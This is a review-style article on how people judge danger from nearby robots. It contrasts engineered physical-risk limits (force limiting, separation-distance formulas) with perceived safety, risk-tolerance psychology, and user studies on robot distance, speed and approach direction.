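# User Risk Tolerance and Preference in Acceptable Robot Behaviour

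## Physical risk, perceived risk and risk tolerance

Robots now work within reach of people in factories and, increasingly, in homes. Engineers have mostly treated safety as preventing injury, which means a robot must either avoid hitting people or hit them too lightly to cause harm. People near a robot also judge for themselves whether it might hurt them, and they act on that judgement. Researchers in human–robot interaction, the study of how people and robots share space and tasks, therefore have to consider both the risk engineers calculate for a movement and the risk people nearby perceive in it.

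A robot arm on a wheeled base crosses a workshop at 0.5 m/s, on a route that passes within 1.2 m of a woman at a bench. Its sensors have detected her, and its brakes would stop it before it reached her even if she turned and walked straight at it. She still steps back and asks a colleague to switch it off.

*Physical risk* is the probability that the robot injures someone, combined with how severe the injury would be. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) uses the same combination, taken from machinery safety, where harm means physical injury or damage to health. In the workshop this risk is very low. *Perceived risk* is how likely and how severe a person thinks harm from the robot would be, and the woman's may be high. The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Danger Scale (PD)* (2025) defines a related term, perceived danger, as the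 anticipation of harm from an actual or imagined encounter, so a person can perceive danger in a robot they have never met. Researchers measure *perceived safety* as a person's sense of being out of danger and at ease near a robot.

*Risk tolerance* is how much perceived risk a person will accept for a given benefit. If the robot were bringing the woman a part she needed, she might accept the same pass without thinking it any less dangerous. *Preference* is what she would rather the robot did for any reason, including reasons unrelated to danger, such as whining motors. *Acceptable behaviour* is robot action that stays within the physical limits and that the people affected are willing to have near them. The robot's pass is within those limits, but it is not acceptable because the woman is unwilling to have it near her. The people affected include the *user*, whom the robot serves or works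 with, and any *bystander*, meaning anyone else it may affect.

Any of these could explain her request. If she overestimates the chance of a collision, demonstrating the brakes might help. If she judges the chance correctly but sees no reason to accept the risk for somebody else's delivery, a demonstration won't help. A quieter motor would help only if the noise bothered her.

Perceived risk can also change with the task, even when the robot is the same. *A Taxonomy of Factors Influencing Perceived Safety in Human–Robot Interaction* (Akalin, Kiselev and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which people watched videos of an eldercare robot. Some wrote that they would feel safer with the robot looking for an object at home than reminding them about an important medicine. Only 27 of the 124 participants left comments, so these may indicate what people consider but not how common those considerations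 are.

### How engineers bound physical risk

Engineers either limit the physical harm a collision can cause or prevent the collision. Both methods appear in ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 revision incorporated ISO/TS 15066, the older specification for collaborative robots, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

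Power and force limiting allows a moving robot to touch someone, provided that the impact transfers too little energy to injure. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) lists the quantities that turn a limit for the body into a limit for the robot. The method treats the struck part of the body as a spring with stiffness $k$ and a maximum permitted force $F_{max}$. A spring pressed to that force stores an energy of $F_{max}^2/2k$. The energy of the impact is $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, where $v$ is the closing speed and $m$ combines the effective masses of the robot ($m_r$) and the body part ($m_h$). Equating the two gives

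$$v_{max} = \frac{F_{max}}{\sqrt{mk}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{m_r} + \frac{1}{m_h}.$$

With an illustrative force limit of 150 N, a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and a combined mass of 4 kg, the permitted closing speed is about 0.47 m/s. Halving the permitted force, as one might for a more delicate part of the body, also halves the permitted speed. The standard limits pressure as well as force because a narrow edge concentrates the same force on less skin.

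The force limits come from experiments. Lasota, Fong and Shah (2017), in *A Survey of Methods for Safe Human-Robot Interaction*, describe collisions between robots and crash-test dummies, tests on pig abdominal tissue, and impacts on human volunteers that let researchers grade pain. Pagliarani and colleagues caution that such figures are reference bounds for the conditions tested. Sharp tools and clamping need separate criteria, as would a robot working near a premature infant's head.

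Speed and separation monitoring aims to prevent contact altogether. The robot slows or stops as a person approaches, so that the gap between them never falls below the *separation distance*, the gap it must keep in order to stop before reaching the person. The watching is usually the job of equipment outside the robot: Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, describe external observer systems that engineers build into the work area. The separation distance is a sum of four lengths:

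$$S = \underbrace{v_h(T_r+T_s)}_{\text{person's travel}} + \underbrace{v_rT_r}_{\text{robot's travel during reaction}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}v_rT_s}_{\text{braking}} + \underbrace{C}_{\text{margin}}$$

Here $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, $T_r$ is the time the system takes to react, and $T_s$ is the time the robot then takes to stop. The factor of one half assumes that the robot brakes evenly, so its average speed while braking is half its initial speed. $C$ covers sensor error. Fuller versions split $C$ into separate allowances. For example, *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* has one for the person's reach and others for errors in locating the robot and the person.

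Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s and the workshop robot moves at 0.5 m/s. Assume also that the system takes 0.1 s to react, the robot takes another 0.3 s to stop, and the margin is 0.1 m. The person covers 0.64 m in those 0.4 s, while the robot covers 0.05 m before braking and 0.075 m during braking. With the margin, the total separation needed is 0.865 m. The robot passed at 1.2 m, about a third of a metre more than this.

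Almost three quarters of that distance comes from the person's own walking, so it depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that ISO 13855, a standard for placing safeguards such as light curtains, sets the speed at 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. But *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a human speed of 0.8 m/s around an arm moving at up to 0.3 m/s in a small workspace. If the arm brakes at a constant rate, the paper's figures give a required gap of about 0.35 m, which would rise to about 0.53 m at a human speed of 1.6 m/s.

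The separation distance is also sensitive to stopping time. If the workshop robot travelled at 1.0 m/s with the same brakes, it would need 0.6 s to stop, the person would have more time to walk into its path, and the separation distance would rise to 1.62 m. How fast a humanoid robot can stop also depends on how it is balancing and where it is in its stride. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* can therefore offer only a bound based on the worst stopping time measured, which the paper does not present as a certified distance.

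Controllers often run the formula in reverse and ask how fast the robot may go at the present distance $d$. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the conventional rule, which in the notation used here is

$$v_{max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT_r)^2 + 2a(d - C)} - aT_r - v_h,$$

where $a$ is the robot's braking deceleration, about 1.67 m/s² in the example. At 1.2 m the workshop robot could legitimately speed up to 0.73 m/s. When the woman steps back to 1.5 m, the limit rises to 0.93 m/s. Her retreat, which to any onlooker means that the robot is too close or too fast, enters the calculation only as extra room.

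The formula uses speeds, times and measurement errors, but not how the person feels, so its result is the same for a technician who has watched the robot brake many times and a visitor who has never seen it move. Following the conventional rule can greatly reduce a robot's output and still leave a worker frightened. In a 15,000-second simulation, Parma and colleagues found that an arm obeying the rule averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 circuits of its task. A controller that could steer around the person completed 994, though it strayed far from the planned path.

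### The four combinations

Physical safety and felt safety vary separately. If a fault delays the sensors in the workshop, so that the system takes 0.4 s to react instead of 0.1 s, the required separation rises to about 1.5 m. The robot still passes at 1.2 m and 0.5 m/s, which is now closer than required, but from the bench this pass looks identical to the one without the fault.

| | She feels safe | She feels unsafe |
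|---|---|---|
| **Physically safe:** the robot needs 0.87 m and has 1.2 m | She carries on working | She steps back and asks for it to be switched off |
| **Physically unsafe:** the robot needs 1.5 m and has 1.2 m | She carries on working, too close for it to stop if she walks towards it | She steps back, and the added distance protects her |

Lasota and colleagues describe a harsher version of the top right-hand case, in which a factory robot wields a sharp cutting tool near workers and stops whenever one of them comes too close. Nobody gets cut, but working beside the robot can still be stressful. Akalin and colleagues conclude from such cases that physical safety is necessary but not sufficient for safe interaction.

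In the bottom left-hand case, people get hurt without warning. This can happen because sensors are delayed or because the robot looks reassuring. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that even a robot that looks soft can deliver a harmful load if it moves fast, has a lot of inertia or contacts the body at a narrow point. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at Figure AI, a maker of humanoid robots, alleged that the company's robots could hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. Although this is an allegation rather than a measurement, a force that large is hard to judge from a robot's shape.

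In the bottom right-hand case, the woman's alarm helps her, although she could not have known about the sensor fault and would also have stepped back from the robot with no fault. A single pass can also fall under both columns, since a colleague at the next bench may feel quite differently about it. A claim that a robot "felt safe" is therefore incomplete unless it says who felt safe.

### What researchers mean by perceived safety

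Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009), in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*, observed that engineering work on robot safety had left out how people perceive it. They defined perceived safety as how dangerous a user judges an encounter with a robot to be and how comfortable the user feels during it. The two usually go together, but a person can be uncomfortable with a robot that stares and still have no doubt that it is harmless. Their questionnaire measures comfort more than perceived danger, since people use it to rate their own state, for instance from anxious to relaxed.

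For Lasota and colleagues, psychological safety requires that a person perceive the interaction as safe and also suffer no discomfort or stress from the robot's motion, appearance, gaze, speech, social conduct or anything else about it. They regard stress as a harm in itself, because it can damage health, and note that it can affect people who deal with a robot only through a remote interface. This makes it harder to separate injury from feeling. Months of strain beside a cutting robot could count as damage to health, which machinery safety includes under harm, even if the robot never breached a limit on force or distance.

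Other terms overlap with these two. Rubagotti, Tusseyeva and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction*, reviewed 114 papers and found no agreed terminology, which made it difficult to search for papers. They treat psychological, mental and subjective safety as synonyms of perceived safety. They count trust and comfort, the most common word across the papers, as related ideas, and stress, fear, anxiety and surprise as signs that perceived safety is missing. Bartneck and colleagues treat comfort as part of perceived safety, while Akalin and colleagues make comfort and trust two of six factors that influence it. A study reporting that slower motion made people "more comfortable" therefore supports a different conclusion under each scheme.

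Akalin and colleagues note that some researchers describe perceived safety as the presence of ease or assurance, while others describe it as the absence of fear or stress. Someone who has not noticed the robot behind her meets the second definition but not the first.

The word "trust" causes the most confusion because it covers both confidence that a robot will do its job and confidence that it will do no harm. A worker might trust a robot completely to deliver its load and still not want it anywhere near her. Rubagotti and colleagues use the word only in the second sense in their review. The terms researchers habitually use may even shape what they look for. In the same review, none of the papers on mobile robots examines trust and none of those on drones examines fear, but this doesn't mean that nobody is afraid of drones.

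## Why people judge a robot's danger differently from a risk calculation

Psychologists began studying the gap between calculated and perceived danger in the 1960s and 1970s, when experts called nuclear power safe and much of the public disagreed. They asked which risks people accept and why some hazards seem worse than others. Their work was not about robots, but it suggests why the woman in the workshop might object to a robot passing her even when it keeps the required separation distance, whatever the shape of its movement.

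### Risks people choose and risks others impose

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate acceptable risk from accident statistics. He assumed that society had already settled on tolerable levels of danger, so existing death rates showed what people would accept. For several activities, he estimated the risk of death and plotted it against the money value of the benefit. The activities people chose were about 1,000 times riskier than those they could not avoid, so he suggested that the public will accept about that much more risk when it is voluntary. He also suggested that acceptable risk grows with about the cube of the benefit.

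Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted curves to Starr's own data and got different exponents. Risk rose with the benefit $B$ to the power 1.8 for voluntary activities and to about the sixth power for involuntary ones. The ratio between the two is then

$$\frac{R_{voluntary}}{R_{involuntary}} \propto \frac{B^{1.8}}{B^{6}} = B^{-4.2},$$

so doubling the benefit shrinks the ratio nearly twentyfold, and at some level of benefit the curves cross. Otway and Cohen called any fixed ratio speculative. They did not trust their own curves much either, since the involuntary one rested on three usable points. One of these was electric power, which Starr valued at about $1,000 per person. Otway and Cohen reached about $100 from other official figures.

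Starr's sorting of activities is also doubtful. He put motor vehicles and commercial aviation on the involuntary curve. In *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016), 75 Americans rated both on a scale from 1 (voluntary) to 7 (involuntary), and the averages were 3.0 and 2.9, nearer the voluntary end. Otway and Cohen still thought that choice and personal control were important in what people accept. The factor of a thousand is much less well supported than that general point, and nobody should use it to set a limit for a robot.

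### Dread, novelty and feeling

Accident records show which risks people put up with but not what they think of them, so in 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly. Members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, judged 30 activities and technologies ranging from swimming to nuclear power. Some rated the risk of dying and others the benefit to society. Everyone then said how much safer each activity would have to be to become acceptable, or how much riskier it could be and still be acceptable. They also rated each risk on nine characteristics, including how new, controllable and dreaded it was.

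In about half of their judgements, participants said the activity should be safer, which contradicts Starr's assumption that people accept the risks they live with. They tolerated somewhat more risk where they saw more benefit, but the correlations were weak (0.31 and 0.42 in the two groups).

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated this study online in 2013 with 75 respondents. They ranked the 30 risks in much the same order as the Oregon group had (a rank correlation of 0.83), but the link between benefit and acceptable risk had disappeared, and perceived risk no longer predicted how much safer people wanted things to be. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, at 77 on a scale where each person gave the least risky item 10, yet on average respondents found that level of risk about right. Motor vehicles scored 50, and the people who had rated risks wanted them nearly eight times safer. Robot designers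 therefore can't infer what someone will tolerate from how dangerous that person thinks the robot is.

Slovic (1987) drew together surveys of this kind and described perceived risk along two dimensions. *Dread* covers hazards that feel uncontrollable, catastrophic or fatal, or that endanger one group while benefiting another. *Unknown risk* covers hazards that are new, delayed, hard to observe or poorly understood. In the 2013 data, the two dimensions accounted for 60% of the variation in perceived risk across the 30 items, but only 21% of the variation in acceptable risk. On the unknown dimension, people unexpectedly rated better-understood hazards as riskier.

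Estimates for single characteristics are uncertain because the nine overlap heavily and there were only 30 items. Each estimate can change a good deal depending on which other characteristics are in the model. With all nine included, people even seemed to rate controllable hazards as riskier. Fox-Glassman and Weber also warn that averages hide differences between people. Agreement among their respondents, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.37 on how risky the items were and less than 0.3 on how much the risk should change.

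"Risk as Feelings" (George Loewenstein, Elke Weber and colleagues, 2001) reviewed experiments on emotion and choice, and argued that fear can diverge from a person's own estimate of the danger and often drives behaviour when it does. Someone may sincerely say that a robot will stop and still step away from it. A review of other people's experiments cannot establish how often this happens, and Weber's later work treats the balance between feeling and deliberation as varying from one decision to another. Fischhoff's team had already asked which risks people dreaded as a gut reaction, so the idea was not entirely new.

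These surveys concern deaths across society, whereas a person beside a robot is thinking about being injured herself in the next few seconds. They also compare different hazards, so they cannot show whether having more control over the same robot would change how dangerous she thinks it is.

### The quiz experiment

In *Do you feel safe with your robot?*, Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi (2022) kept the robot the same and changed how it behaved. Twenty-seven people aged 20 to 37, mostly students without a technical background, played a general-knowledge quiz with Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 cm tall. Eighteen had never seen a real robot. Participants sat alone with Pepper while an experimenter behind one-way glass secretly handled its speech recognition.

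Participants went through five conditions, each lasting three or four minutes, and filled in questionnaires after every one. The table shows the average ratings. Higher numbers mean people felt safer, more comfortable, more in control or more trusting.

| Condition and intended target | What the robot did | Safety (1–5) | Comfort (1–7) | Control (1–8) | Trust (0–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Asked easy questions and gave neutral feedback | 3.70 | 5.02 | 5.30 | 85.6 |
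| Comfort | Disparaged every answer, right or wrong | 3.34 | 3.99 | 4.25 | 69.8 |
| Perceived safety, through unpredictability | Announced an error, slept for 30 seconds, then approached with an alarm sounding and opened and closed its hands; later turned its head oddly | 3.54 | 4.55 | 5.10 | 74.0 |
| Sense of control | Came to about 0.6 m, set arithmetic problems and demanded an answer every 1.5 seconds | 2.97 | 3.56 | 2.82 | 68.0 |
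| Trust | Stopped responding, marked correct answers wrong and blamed its microphone | 2.90 | 3.41 | 3.98 | 43.0 |

People felt significantly less safe than at baseline only when the robot badgered them or stopped working properly. The condition meant to lower perceived safety directly had almost no effect on it. Akalin and colleagues suggest people forgave odd behaviour that was brief and didn't disrupt the quiz. They report that this condition didn't change the other factors either, although their comparisons show a significant fall in trust. The robot also came to about 0.6 m from people in this condition, so closeness alone probably doesn't explain why they felt unsafe when it badgered them.

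When a person's safety rating rose or fell between conditions, their ratings of comfort (correlation 0.78), control (0.72) and trust (0.67) tended to move with it. These correlations partly reflect overlap in the questionnaire, because the eight items that measured perceived safety included scales from "uncomfortable" to "comfortable", from "lack in control" to "in control" and from "unreliable" to "reliable".

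People who scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions, felt less safe (a correlation of −0.56) and less in control (−0.74). Men gave an average safety rating of 3.67 and women 3.06. The sample had only ten men and 17 women, so these differences are worth investigating further but are not reliable estimates for the wider population.

A wristband recorded skin conductance and the intervals between heartbeats. The researchers discarded 11 people's data because the signals were poor, which left 16 people. They trained classifiers to tell whether a stretch of signal came from a condition that the person had rated above or below their own average for safety. The better classifier was right 79% of the time, against 57% for the best one using facial expressions. However, neighbouring stretches overlapped heavily, so a good score on held-back stretches doesn't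 show that the method would work on a new person. Average heart rate was highest during the baseline, when people said they felt safest. The researchers attributed its later decline to fading novelty.

The baseline always came first, so tiredness or fading goodwill could explain some of the later drop in ratings. The researchers varied the order of the other conditions and found no difference in safety ratings between the two orders, but with 13 or 14 people in each group they could have missed one. The conditions also mixed several possible causes, since the badgering combined closeness, pressure and mental arithmetic, and a robot that ignores speech is confusing as well as unreliable. Several participants said they felt comfortable because the experimenter could step in. The experiment therefore shows that a robot's social behaviour and failures can change how safe young adults feel in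 a laboratory, but not how people would react to a machine that could seriously hurt them.

### Five factors around a robot

The later taxonomy by Akalin and colleagues lists six influences on perceived safety: context of use, comfort, experience and familiarity, predictability and transparency, sense of control, and trust. They drew the list from published research and their own user studies, but did not measure how much each influence matters. The list overlaps only partly with the influences suggested by general research on risk, which also include benefit and choice.

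**A robot may seem more dangerous to people who cannot stop it themselves.** One quiz participant said she felt trapped when the robot came close, because she had to stay seated and could not move away. Others pressed the button on the sensor wristband, hoping it controlled the robot, and one did so seven times. The woman in the workshop has to ask a colleague to switch the robot off. A stop button at her bench might reassure her, though no quiz participant had one. Some of that reassurance would be justified, because a working button would also protect her if the sensors failed.

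**Familiarity.** People with experience of robots stay closer to them, according to a study that Akalin and colleagues cite. This could be because experience calms people or because calm people seek out robots. A familiar appearance may not make a robot seem safer. In a second study they cite, people judged an android, built to look like a person, less safe than a humanoid robot or a small robot called Keepon. One possible explanation is Mori's "uncanny valley" hypothesis, that a near-perfect human likeness provokes revulsion.

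**Visible benefit.** Fox-Glassman and Weber set out a simple model of how benefit enters a decision, which Weber developed with other colleagues:

$$\text{willingness to take the risk} = PB - b \cdot PR.$$

$PB$ is the benefit the person perceives, $PR$ is the risk they perceive, and $b$ is how heavily they weigh risk against benefit. In the workshop, a delivery meant for the woman herself would raise $PB$ and leave $PR$ unchanged. The 2013 survey found no link between benefit and acceptable risk, but it compared averages across 30 unrelated hazards, which is a poor test of how one person weighs the risk and benefit of one robot. Akalin and colleagues left testing the effect of benefit to future experiments.

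People judge a robot's danger partly by whether they chose to be exposed to it. Someone who buys a robot has accepted some risk from it, while a visitor or a neighbour in the corridor has not. If the general research on risk carries over to robots, bystanders should object sooner than users to the same behaviour. The quiz could not test this because all its participants had volunteered in return for a lunch coupon.

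**Not knowing what the robot senses.** Many quiz participants could not tell whether the robot had failed or their English pronunciation was at fault, and they described the robot as a black box. Akalin and colleagues added transparency to their list of factors after hearing these comments. They define transparency as understanding what a robot is doing now and why, and predictability as being able to anticipate its next action. The woman in the workshop has a more serious version of this problem. The robot has detected her, but she can see no sign that it has.

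Signals can help people feel safer around robots. The taxonomy cites one study in which pedestrians felt safer around automated vehicles that had an external display, and another in which an approaching robot's gaze had a similar effect. But people have to notice the signal, and many participants didn't seem to notice when the quiz robot explained that its microphone was faulty.

### Perceived risk and error

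Some of these differences may be errors in how people judge risk. *Risk within reason* argues, in the context of public policy, that society overreacts to unlikely but striking dangers and to frontier technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, while doing too little about voluntary risks such as cars and diet. A home robot fits the description of a frontier technology fairly well. If the woman in the workshop believes that the robot can't detect her, she is mistaken, and her mistake could lead the factory to give up a useful machine.

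But some of her reasons may not be estimates of risk. She hasn't miscalculated if she refuses to bear even a small risk for somebody else's delivery, and neither has a bystander who objects that nobody asked for his consent. An engineer may think either of them unreasonable, but the disagreement is about fairness and consent.

She may also know things the engineer doesn't. The calculation in the workshop assumed that the robot needs 0.3 s to stop. If a coolant leak has left the floor slippery and stopping takes 0.6 s, the required separation distance rises from 0.87 m to 1.42 m, and a pass at 1.2 m is too close. A worker who has seen the puddle is right to step back, because the engineer's figure is out of date.

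Homes have more of these gaps. A frail man may lose his balance getting out of a robot's way and break a hip without the robot touching him. A dog may lie too low for a laser scanner to detect, or pull its owner into the robot's path. Akalin and colleagues point out that an intruder could take control of a domestic robot's movements through its internet connection, which no formula for stopping distance covers. Engineers can add such hazards to a risk assessment once they know about them, but the person who lives in the home will often know about them first.

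Alarm isn't necessarily a reliable warning. The woman stepped back whether or not the sensors were delayed, so her retreat didn't indicate whether there was a fault. A worker who objects only when the floor is wet is responding to that hazard, but one who objects just as much when it is dry is objecting for some other reason, which may still be a good one.

Experts also misjudge probability. Research has found that they are overconfident in their estimates and rely too readily on small samples. A new robot usually provides only a small sample, because it has a short record in the building where it works. More information does not reliably change how people see a risk, so the engineer would do better to ask the woman what she thinks could go wrong before demonstrating the brakes. If she mentions the coolant, the engineer needs to correct the stopping time before the demonstration.

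## Why people reject robot motion that never touches them

People near a moving robot usually have to judge its motion before it stops. They see it move, predict where it will go, estimate whether they could get out of the way if it continued, and react. Researchers have tested parts of this sequence separately, so it is a way to organise the evidence rather than an established model. It helps explain why a robot with good brakes can still alarm people, since they often react before it has stopped.

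Suppose the workshop robot drives straight at the woman from 3.5 m away at 0.5 m/s, and its controller will stop it 0.5 m short of her. It travels at full speed for nearly six seconds and brakes only in the last 0.3 s. Until then it moves exactly as it would if it were going to hit her. When it starts to brake, it is close enough to reach her in 1.15 s at full speed. If she needs two seconds to get off her stool and step aside, she has to move before she can tell whether the robot will stop.

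### Alarm begins during the approach

People seem to react most strongly while a robot is approaching, rather than when it is nearest. *Mapping Safe Zones for Co-located Human-UAV Interaction* (Abioye, Bidgood and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Bretin and colleagues in which 42 people watched a small drone hover far away, fly towards them and hover close by, both in a real room and in virtual reality. The participants found the approach more stressful than either hover, even though the drone was closer during the second one.

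Zhou, Takashita and colleagues (2026), in *SRL Proxemics*, looked for the same moment with robots that people wear. Eighteen people wore a backpack with two robotic arms, which exchanged cups with them and helped them sort packages. A concealed operator moved the arms through a mechanical linkage. In one condition, the operator followed a fixed script. In the other, participants watched the motion, criticised it and wrote their own rules for where and how the arms could move, which the operator followed. Sensors on the forearm recorded skin conductance, which rises with arousal.

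The response was strongest as an arm approached and entered the space near the body, with a median of 0.55 on a standardised scale. It was weaker while the arm handed something over, held an object steady or withdrew. The rules made a clear difference only during entry, when the median response was 0.85 under the script and 0.25 under participants' own rules. Participants rated the arms as safer under their own rules (3.33 against 3.00 out of 5) but more intelligent under the script.

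Zhou and colleagues conclude that people perceive the most risk at entry. That is plausible, but skin conductance also rises with surprise and attention, and entry usually came at the start of a sequence, when a still arm began to move. The safety ratings covered each condition as a whole, so they can't show which phase worried people. Participants had also rehearsed the motions they wrote rules for, so familiarity may explain part of the difference. Several people described some approaches as too close or a bit scary, but nobody pressed the stop button.

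### Distance and Hall's zones

The anthropologist Edward Hall divided the distances people keep from each other into four zones: intimate (up to 0.46 m), personal (0.46 to 1.22 m), social (1.22 to 3.66 m) and public (3.66 to 7.62 m). Robot designers often borrow these figures, but people don't reliably keep to them around robots. *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* (2021) describes an earlier study in which 60% of people kept a normal social distance from a robot. The other 40% came so close that another person would have found it threatening or intimate.

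*Come Closer* (2023) reports that people who spoke to a robot receptionist stood 0.41 m to 1.47 m away, mostly within Hall's personal zone rather than the social zone the researchers expected. In *Should a small robot have a small personal space?* (2020), people stood an average of 0.48 m from a small humanoid, but a few had to come close to read the instructions. The distance people keep can therefore reflect their eyesight or task as much as how safe they feel.

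Whether the person or the robot is moving also matters. Someone who walks up to a stationary robot chooses the distance and can leave, whereas someone approached by a robot has to wait for it to stop. Hall's zones give one distance for the whole person, but the people wearing robotic arms drew different boundaries around different parts of their bodies. Seventeen of the 18 wanted the arms about an arm's length from their heads, while 15 accepted near-contact around their hands and forearms during a task. Many would let a robotic arm come within a hand's width of the torso if they expected it.

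Wojciechowska, Frey and colleagues (2019), in *Collocated Human-Drone Interaction*, tested Hall's zones with a drone 58 cm wide in a protective hull. Twenty-four people stood in a large hall while it flew towards them and hovered for five seconds at 0.5, 1.2 or 2.4 m. On a scale from 1 to 5, comfort at 0.5 m was 0.54 below the experiment's average. At the two longer distances it wasn't significantly above average, though people felt calmer and more in control there and ranked 1.2 m first. Each distance was a separate flight, so the study didn't test whether comfort recovers after a drone that has come too close backs away. The researchers labelled the distances intimate, personal and social, but by Hall's figures 0.5 m is already in the personal zone and 1.2 m is at its outer edge.

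A robot's posture can also affect how close people let it come. In *CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2026), a 1.18 m tall humanoid walked straight towards 41 seated people at 0.4 m/s, with its arms down or stretched 25, 35 or 45 cm in front of its chest. Each person pressed a button when the robot reached the limit of what felt comfortable. People stopped it 31–36 cm further away when its arms were fully stretched than when they were down. If the distance was measured from the robot's body, people allowed for most of the arms' 45 cm reach but not all of it, so its hands stopped 9–14 cm closer to them than its chest did with the arms down.

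Gao and colleagues repeated the test in a room 2.5 m wide and another twice as wide. Room size changed people's comfort but made no detectable difference to where they stopped the robot, so a designer who recorded only stopping distances would miss the difference in comfort.

People's answers vary most for drones. In *Investigation of Human-Robot Comfort with a small Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, Acharya, Bevins and Duncan had 16 people say "stop" when a ground robot or a drone came too close. Abioye and colleagues asked 18 students to press a key whenever a drone made them uncomfortable, and mapped the drone's position at each press. They discarded four students' data because the flight paths were inconsistent. The table compares their results with others.

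| Study | Robot | What people did | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acharya and colleagues | Ground robot | Stopped it as it approached | 0.37 m |
| *Should a small robot have a small personal space?* | Small humanoid | Walked up to it | 0.48 m |
| Acharya and colleagues | Drone, 54 cm wide | Stopped it as it approached | 0.66 m |
| Gao and colleagues | Humanoid, 1.18 m tall | Stopped it as it approached | 0.88–1.47 m, depending on posture, before one person in five would stop it |
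| Wojciechowska and colleagues | Drone, 58 cm wide | Ranked three hovering distances | 1.2 m preferred |
| Abioye and colleagues | Drone, 45 cm wide | Reported any discomfort | Discomfort below 2 m |

Acharya and colleagues' drone was larger than the one Abioye and colleagues used, so size can't explain why people let it come much closer. The larger drone flew smoothly at 0.2 m/s, while human pilots flew the smaller one less predictably. The tasks also differed, and a person can feel uneasy about a drone without wanting it to stop. No single figure in the table gives the distance at which people feel safe around robots.

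### Speed and acceleration

Studies of speed disagree even more than studies of distance. Rubagotti and colleagues report that Arai and colleagues used questionnaires and skin conductance to measure mental strain in an experiment with an industrial arm, and recommended that such an arm stay at least 2 m from people and never exceed 0.5 m/s. Wojciechowska and colleagues' participants ranked a drone flying at 0.5 m/s above one flying at 0.25 or 1 m/s, and their comfort was 0.54 below average at the highest speed. But Bretin and colleagues found that speed made no difference to comfort.

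*The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (Howell, Kolb and colleagues, 2023) tested speed on 40 students who had never worked with a physical robot. Each student screwed nuts onto bolts while a robot arm removed blocks from the same table, and rated their comfort after each of 12 rounds. The arm averaged either 0.10 or 0.19 m/s, worked either inside or outside the area the student's hands needed, and took either a direct path or one designed to reveal its target. Five students were assigned to each of the eight combinations. Students were clearly less comfortable when the arm worked in their area, and their comfort also fluctuated more from round to round. Speed had no detectable effect.

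These results conflict less if people respond to the time they have to get away, rather than to speed itself. At a distance $d$ and a closing speed $v$, that time is

$$t = \frac{d}{v}.$$

An arm 0.3 m from someone's hand would take about 3.1 s to reach it at the slower of Howell and colleagues' speeds and 1.6 s at the faster one. Most people can pull a hand away in much less time than either. A drone approaching at 1 m/s from 1.2 m away would arrive in 1.2 s, which might be barely enough time for a standing person to step aside. In Rubagotti and colleagues' review of industrial arms, people accepted higher speeds and accelerations when the arm was further away, which supports this explanation. The explanation may not cover Bretin and colleagues' result, but their drone was less than 10 cm across, and people may not have thought it could do them much harm at any speed.

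Acceleration affects what people think a robot is doing. Lopez, Aycard and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction*, had 111 people work near a robot arm that moved out of their way. The arm either sped up or slowed down as it moved, and kept a small or large clearance. People rated each version on ten pairs of adjectives using a four-point scale.

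When the arm slowed down, people judged it more hesitant (about 2.5 against 2.2 when it sped up). They also judged it weaker, more fragile and rougher, but the difference for roughness was only about 0.1 of a point. With ten scales, one or two of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Clearance had no significant effect on any rating, and none of the four versions made the task feel more demanding. Lopez and colleagues didn't measure perceived safety, and a robot that looks strong and confident may still frighten people.

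People notice jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, as a jolt. In *Should a small robot have a small personal space?*, a small humanoid leaned back when someone came too close, which startled some participants, who found the movement too fast and abrupt. Rubagotti and colleagues also report that people felt safer during handovers when the robot avoided abrupt motion. None of these experiments varied jerk alone, so they don't establish a numerical limit for it.

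### Direction of approach

In the ground robot studies that Wojciechowska and colleagues review, people were most comfortable when a robot approached from the front left or front right, and least comfortable when it came from directly ahead or behind. In their own experiment, participants preferred a drone to come from straight ahead. An approach from behind lowered comfort by 0.87, the largest drop in the experiment.

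Those flights differed in more than the drone's direction. The rear approach started only 3 m from the person and rose to a height of 3 m instead of 1.75 m, and some people were surprised to feel the wind from the propellers. The flight from the front right included a 45-degree turn towards the person, which may have made it harder to anticipate than the straight flight.

Curved paths did better in two other studies. In the virtual-reality experiment *Behavioral Effects of a Delivery Drone on Feelings of Uncertainty*, 45 people felt less uncertain when a delivery drone followed a curved path rather than an orthogonal one, and some called the curve more natural. Zhou and colleagues' participants also wanted robotic arms to approach in an arc. They disliked a hand that popped straight up towards the face, but felt forewarned when the whole arm rose. A curve can keep the robot in view and show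 early that the robot isn't heading straight for the person, which may matter more than the side it approaches from.

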